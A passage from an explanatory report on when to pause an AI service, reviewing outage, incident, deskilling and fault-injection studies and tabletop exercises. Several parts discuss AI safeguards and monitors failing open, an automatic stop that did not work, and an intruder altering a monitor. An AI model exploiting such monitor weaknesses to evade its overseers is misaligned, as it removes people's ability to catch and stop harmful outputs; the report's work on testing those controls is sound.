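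In a later version of their study, with more than 36,000 users, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code in the short term after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Beginners may have improved because they no longer spent time on poor suggestions. Given these mixed results, the 50% figure is not a safe estimate of how much work is lost in an AI outage. Code on GitHub is also only part of a programmer's work, and more code is not always more valuable.

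Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao (2024) studied outages rather than a ban in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* They found that share trading volume fell while ChatGPT was down. It fell more for companies with news just before or during the outage, when investors would most want help reading an announcement. This makes it less likely that the fall was a coincidence. But less trading is not necessarily a loss, since some of the missing trades may have been unwise or only delayed.

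Neither study measured harm to anyone who relied on ChatGPT for something urgent. They also predate the agents that now do several days' work for each day of a researcher's time at OpenAI. An outage today could interrupt much more work and leave it half finished. The 2023 results show that people had begun to depend on ChatGPT within months of its release, but they are weak evidence of the effects of stopping a service in 2026.

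### Does an announced threshold cause a rush?

Publishing a stopping rule in advance lets customers prepare, but it may also change how they behave just before the stop. In share trading, economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose trading halts when an index has fallen by 5%, and it is already down by 4%. An investor who planned to sell in the afternoon may sell at once, for fear of being unable to later. If many investors do this, their sales push the index down to the threshold. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994).

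China's stock market in January 2016 is the usual example. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January. Each time, it fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of reopening. On 7 January the whole trading day, including the halt, lasted about half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

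The speed of the second fall is consistent with a magnet effect, but investors had other reasons to sell. China's currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Nobody can separate these causes with only two days to study and no similar market without the rule for comparison. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, supports the theory with a mathematical model in which a halt makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it. The model shows how a rush could happen but doesn't estimate how often that occurs.

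The American halts of March 2020 suggest the opposite. The index did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of the four days. An industry working group reported in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market as intended, and it did not find a significant magnet effect. The group included the exchanges that run the system, so it was not independent. The American thresholds are also six points apart, compared with two in China, which leaves more room for prices to settle after a halt. The Chinese and American results could therefore both be right under each market's own rules.

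Customers of an AI service usually can't tell when a threshold is near because they don't know how many alerts the operator has received. A rush is more likely if the operator announces at noon that it will pause the service at one o'clock. Customers might then submit as much work as possible during an hour when the safeguards are in doubt. An operator can prevent this by limiting requests before announcing the pause. No study has measured whether AI users behave this way, so the trading evidence is a reason to plan for a rush but doesn't show that one will happen.

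### Failures in a large model-serving system

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classifies 156 serious incidents that occurred between April and June 2025 in a Microsoft system that runs AI models for customers.

| Cause | Incidents | Share | Most common problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the software that runs the model) | 94 | 60% | Requests that took too long; exhausted memory or processors |
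| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Faulty set-up templates; faulty machines |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or incorrect information attached to requests |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Faults while staff were releasing changes |

Five engineers classified the incidents. When they reclassified a sample of 31, about 90% of the labels matched, so the categories are reasonably clear. The study covers only incidents that Microsoft rated 2 or 2.5 on a scale from 0, the most critical, to 4, so it does not describe the most critical failures.

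Staff took no action beyond monitoring in 75 of the 156 incidents (48%). They changed code or settings in 44, added capacity in 15, restarted or rebalanced machines in 14, rerouted traffic in seven, and withdrew a model deployment in one.

Ranganathan and colleagues recommend automating restarts and traffic rerouting because, they say, these restore service faster than code changes. That is plausible, but they do not publish recovery times for each method. In one example, a customer's rate of timed-out requests fell from 2.72% to 0.47% between February and March 2025, after engineers changed how the system handled long requests. This is a before-and-after comparison for a single customer. They say other customers improved too, but withhold the data as confidential.

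In April, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours to resolve, and in May a quarter took more than about 49. A hospital that rented a model from such a system could exceed a four-hour impact tolerance many times over, although not every incident would have stopped every request. Nearly all the incidents affected only one endpoint (an address through which customers reach a model), so a second endpoint would often have been a workable fallback.

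#### Does the study count wrong answers?

The study has only one relevant category, invalid output caused by a configuration mistake, which makes up about 19% of the 25 configuration incidents, or roughly five cases. In these cases the system had, for example, encoded or decoded text incorrectly. Another program can usually detect such a fault because it cannot read the result.

The study has no category for fluent but wrong answers, or for safeguards that have stopped working. It lists an error code for each of its 156 incidents, but these failures often produce no error code. For example, the content filter in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service fails open, meaning that text passes through unfiltered when the filter stops working. Patients could receive unchecked medical advice for hours, and this kind of count would not include it.

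The same limit applies to the study's finding that automatic monitoring detected 74% of the incidents before a customer reported them. The figure covers only failures that somebody eventually noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how many silent failures, such as the bugs that degraded Claude for weeks in 2025, a company would catch.

The large number of incidents that needed no repair is also specific to this kind of failure. An overloaded system may recover when traffic falls, but lower traffic will not remove an intruder who has altered a monitor. Waiting is therefore a much better response to a slow service than to one that may have been compromised.

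### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

The Microsoft study covers availability failures, whereas Perez examined incidents in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that a non-profit organisation compiles from published reports. He took 1,400 incidents from a May 2026 version and removed 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

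Perez found no stop in 972 of the incidents, or 80%. His definition is strict, and withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In one of his examples, a security robot at a shopping centre ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The centre took its robots out of service within days, but Perez classifies the incident as having no stop.

In the other 241 incidents, something did interrupt the system:

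| What stopped it | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

People and institutions therefore made 87% of the recorded stops. Automatic cut-offs may work more often than this suggests, because one that acts within a second may prevent any harm and leave nothing to report.

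#### Coding by two language models

Perez had two language models from competing companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the incidents by answering a set of questions he wrote. Neither model saw the other's answers. He resolved their disagreements using rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set, and decided only the hardest cases himself.

The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents. This figure overstates their reliability, because most incidents had no stop, and two coders who often answered "no stop" would frequently agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of cases. On whether a stop would have been possible, the models agreed in only 60%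 of cases, and kappa was 0.32.

Models from different companies can also make the same mistake. When Perez checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. He had chosen difficult and important cases, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower. The overall finding is more robust than the details, because if he had resolved the contested cases the other way, the share without a stop would have risen to about 86%.

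#### What was missing

Perez also asked whether somebody could have stopped the system. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had the means but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but there was a technical, legal or institutional gap. He classified the gap as technical if engineers would have had to build a new way to stop the system, and as legal or institutional if a way existed but nobody had the authority or duty to use it.

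| Type of harm | Legal or institutional gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The high shares attributed to legal gaps depend partly on a coding rule. Perez treated harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as faked videos, as a legal gap, although he accepts that platforms cannot reliably screen out such content beforehand. A reader who thinks screening is the real problem would classify many of these cases as technical.

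The physical harms are more relevant to the hospital. Of the 51 technical gaps in the physical-harm cases, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. A legal power to switch off the appointment line would not have helped in such cases if nobody could detect the dangerous reply in time. The hospital's output monitor is an attempt to detect such replies. The gap was also technical in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that act with little supervision. This is a small number of cases, and the models' classifications matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

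#### The bias of reported incidents

The 80% figure describes incidents that became public, which are not typical of all failures. A developer that notices a fault and pauses its service before anyone is hurt has little reason to publicise it. If operators stopped half of all harmful failures in time, but a stopped failure were only a quarter as likely to enter the database as one that continued, 20% of the entries would record a stop, the same share that Perez found.

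The database includes some near misses, so it can capture successful stops, but nobody knows how many it omits. It also over-represents visible harms such as faked videos, and half its incidents date from 2024 or later. Perez acknowledges these limits and warns against treating the mix of incidents as representative.

Another bias affects the choice between continuity and integrity. The database collects harm in which an AI system played a part, so it is unlikely to include a patient harmed because an AI service was switched off. Perez also did not assess whether stopping each system would have done more good than harm. His results suggest that operators and authorities often fail to stop harmful systems, but they cannot show that operators in general stop systems too rarely.

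### What a cost comparison can use

These studies supply only some of the quantities that the expected-cost model needs.

| Quantity | What the studies supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an outage | Deaths and lost revenue after attacks on hospitals; crowding nearby; lost programming output | The hourly cost of deliberately stopping one AI service that has a fallback |
| Length of an outage | Repair times for one large AI system; recovery times for hospitals | The time needed to show that a suspect service is sound |
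| Probability that safeguards are compromised | No usable rate | The number of alarms, and how many were true |
| Harm of running on without safeguards | Examples, but no rate | How many bad outputs reach people, and what they do |
| Effect of degraded mode | Nothing direct | A comparison of full and reduced service during similar incidents |

Even a rough estimate of the harm from an outage is useful, because it shows how likely and how harmful tampering would have to be to justify a shutdown. Suppose that a hospital with 300 Medicare patients discovers an intruder and considers switching everything off, and that the shutdown would do as much harm as an average ransomware attack. The central estimate of that harm is 3.8 additional deaths, with a range of about 1.2 to 6.4. If there is a 50% chance that the intruder can alter patients' records, switching off is the better choice only if such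 alterations would cause more than about 7.6 deaths, with a range of about 2.5 to 13 for that threshold.

No study shows whether altered records would do that much harm. But the calculation suggests that the hospital should first try to isolate the records and keep the scanners and telephones working, if it can do so safely. If the intruder is about to lock every system anyway, most of those deaths would happen whatever the hospital decided, so switching off early would cause far fewer deaths than calculated.

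The missing probability is the easiest gap to fill, because operators already have most of the data. For each alarm, a company could record what it suspected, what it did, and whether the safeguard was compromised. If six of 200 alarms of one kind had been real compromises, an engineer responding to the next such alarm could start from an estimate of 3% instead of a guess. The record would have to include false alarms, which public databases and case reports almost always leave out.

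## Experiments and exercises: does the fallback work?

A pause does the least harm when something else can do the work. If the hospital expects its clerks to halve the loss from an outage, it will stop the line once the probability of a compromise passes 8%. But if the clerks are out of practice and remove only a quarter of the loss, the right threshold is 12%, so a hospital that overrates its clerks will stop the line too early. Experiments can show how well people and backup systems take over, although most use tasks much simpler than answering patients.

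### Taking back control from a machine

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had participants do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. When the system failed, participants with low situation awareness (a poor grasp of what was going on) took longer to make decisions on their own. Participants kept more situation awareness when the automation left them more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working on the problem to passively watching.

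In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much the machine did, then calculated the correlation between this ranking and the ranking of people's results. A correlation of 1 means more automation always went with better results, and −1 means it always went with worse ones.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
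|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people take the task back | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The effect was strongest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. At most six experiments included this change, and among them the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The appointment line goes further, because it chooses a new slot and also books it. If it proposed slots and a clerk picked one, the hospital would save less labour, but the clerk would probably be better prepared to work alone.

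The pooled figures show the direction of the effect but not its size in minutes or mistakes, because the researchers ranked results by statistical significance. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. None of the experiments let people practise with a failure first, so the results do not show how much rehearsal would help. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider essentially unpredictable. They would rather study those workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they find.

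### Doctors working without their AI

Some evidence comes from experienced doctors performing colonoscopies in their normal work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

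In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they detected adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

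The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but there are several reasons not to read it simply as lost skill:

- The comparison is between two periods, so a trend over time, a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain it, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.
- The centres' workload nearly doubled, from 795 examinations to 1,382 including those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from waiting lists.
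- The rate fell furthest at the centre that had started highest, at 39.7%. An unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.
- The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without AI before the tool was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, either their skill had declined so far that the AI could not make up for it, or something else about the later period made adenomas harder to find or less common.

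Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination because the AI reliably did this part. They consider this harmless unless the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or misleading. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two colleagues said their study generated hypotheses, and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

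A Norwegian trial came closer to testing the withdrawal of AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

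| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days between AI days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. The AI had not helped them, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and more than a year passed on average between their first and last phases, so ordinary practice could have hidden a decline.

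Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. That would reassure a hospital planning to give up an AI tool permanently more than one facing a sudden outage or pause, when staff have no time to readjust. The Norwegian results after removal are averages over months, so a bad first week could go unnoticed.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and more than 4,700 examinations at one centre. It found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas improved, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). The team included developers of the AI system, and the doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. Together, the colonoscopy studies do not establish that AI makes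 experienced doctors worse, but they give hospitals good reason to measure how well their doctors perform without it.

### Taking a chatbot away

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients and seasons. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online. One group could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, and the other worked alone. The experimenters then removed the AI and gave both groups the same last three problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

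| Task | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment gives a better estimate of the effect on fractions. In the first, participants had to solve at least three of the early problems to stay in the analysis, which was easier with an AI that could supply the answers. That rule may have kept weaker participants in the AI group while removing them from the other group. The second experiment instead tested everyone's unaided ability at the start. The gap between the groups was then six points rather than 17, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

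How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Liu and colleagues caution that participants chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference.

Three features of the experiments limit how far their results apply to hospital staff. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments did not measure the effects of months of use or how soon people recover. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had less reason to keep trying than a nurse with a bleeding patient on the phone. The group without AI had also just practised on a dozen similar problems, so part of the gap may be due to practice the AI users missed rather than ability they lost.

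In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 secondary-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those who had it did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the AI designed to tutor students largely prevented this harm, and cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss of skill. These students were learning something new, so their results apply mainly to clerks hired after the AI line opened, rather than to those who had already booked appointments by hand for ten years.

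People may also misjudge how well they perform without AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants who had played a board game with AI help did not reliably outperform others when they later played without it, but they rated their own success higher. Clerks who confidently tell a manager that they could cope with an outage may therefore be wrong.

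A drill would give better evidence. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and recording performance separately with and without it. The hospital could send all calls to the clerks for one quiet hour a month, with the line on standby, and count the calls answered, the bookings made correctly and the urgent cases passed to a nurse. Van de Sande and colleagues report no trial of whether such practice preserves skill, but even if it does not, the counts would measure the fallback's capacity, which the hospital would otherwise have to guess.

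### Breaking the system on purpose

Engineers test technical fallbacks by fault injection, which means causing a failure deliberately and watching what happens. Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to deal with the consequences. For the appointment line, a test on a copy of the service with invented callers could go like this:

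1. The engineers write down what should happen. If the monitor stops, for example, questions about fasting and tablets should go to a recorded message within five seconds.
2. They stop the monitor. In later runs they make it slow, make it return an empty answer, and make it approve everything.
3. They check what the callers heard, whether the alarm reached the engineer on call, and whether any unfinished booking was left behind.
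4. They restore the monitor and plant bad replies to confirm that it catches them.

The later runs in the second step matter most because a complete stop is the easiest fault to detect. A less obvious fault, an empty answer, caused the safety check in Gemini CLI to fail open. A test can also reveal that a backup shares the original's fault, but only if engineers inject the right fault. At NATS, a test with a faulty flight plan would have revealed the shared fault, whereas cutting the power to the main flight-planning computer would not have. Similarly, if OpenAI had staged a forbidden connection in its September training run, it might have learned in advance that the automatic stop did not work.

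Switching to another language model needs a further test, because a fallback can answer every call and still do the job badly. Suppose the hospital puts 1,000 invented calls through its usual model and an older one. Both answer every call, so uptime is 100% for each, but the usual model completes 950 calls correctly and the older one 850. Switching would lower task success from 95% to 85% without changing uptime.

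Even the success rate can be misleading, because some failures do more harm than others. If the older model passes its 150 failures to a nurse, they mainly take up the nurse's time. But the hospital might be better off closing the line if the model tells those callers it has rescheduled their operations when it hasn't. Urgent calls need to be counted separately, since they could make up most of the failures and still barely affect the overall success rate.

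Several faults appear only during the switch. The second model may not receive the first half of the conversation, or may write its booking commands in a form that the calendar rejects. Instructions tuned for one model may work less well on another. If a provider's outage sends thousands of customers to the same alternative at once, that service may slow down when the hospital needs it. A fallback that sits unused for a year can stop working without anyone noticing, whereas operators get steady evidence about the quality of one in constant use, as Opus 4.8 is for the requests that Fable 5 does not handle.

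### Rehearsing the decision to stop

Drills for clerks and fault injection do not test the people who must order the stop. Organisations usually rehearse that decision in a tabletop exercise, in which participants sit together, receive reports of an invented incident and say what they would do. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a four-hour tabletop exercise with more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry, who worked through a simulated security incident in a system that used AI. According to the agency's announcement, participants practised sharing information and coordinating a response. The announcement did not cover whether they would have stopped the system, or how long they would have taken to decide.

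Those are the results an AI operator most needs. In OpenAI's September incident, most of the delay came after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A discussion in which everyone agrees within a minute to "pause the run" would not have revealed that delay. A better exercise would start with a real alert on a harmless test run, at night and without warning, and measure the time until the run stops.

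Commercial pressure is harder to reproduce. Nobody in an exercise loses a customer or has to explain a false alarm to the chief executive, so participants can safely choose the cautious option. Organisers can make that choice less comfortable by making one player responsible for contracts and downtime penalties and having another speak for patients who cannot get through, but the players still know that the money and the patients are imaginary. Their willingness to stop in an exercise is therefore weak evidence that they would stop in a real incident. If they are reluctant even in an exercise, that is a serious warning.

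Organisers of exercises also tend to assume that all the players are on the same side. They could secretly ask one player to act as a colleague bribed by an attacker, who argues for keeping the service open or vouches for a false repair. This would test whether the two-person rule for restarting works when one of the two is lying. But players who suspect a hidden traitor will question everybody, because an accusation has no lasting consequences in a game. At work, an engineer would have to doubt someone they have trusted for years because of one unexplained login, and keep working with that person if the suspicion proved wrong.
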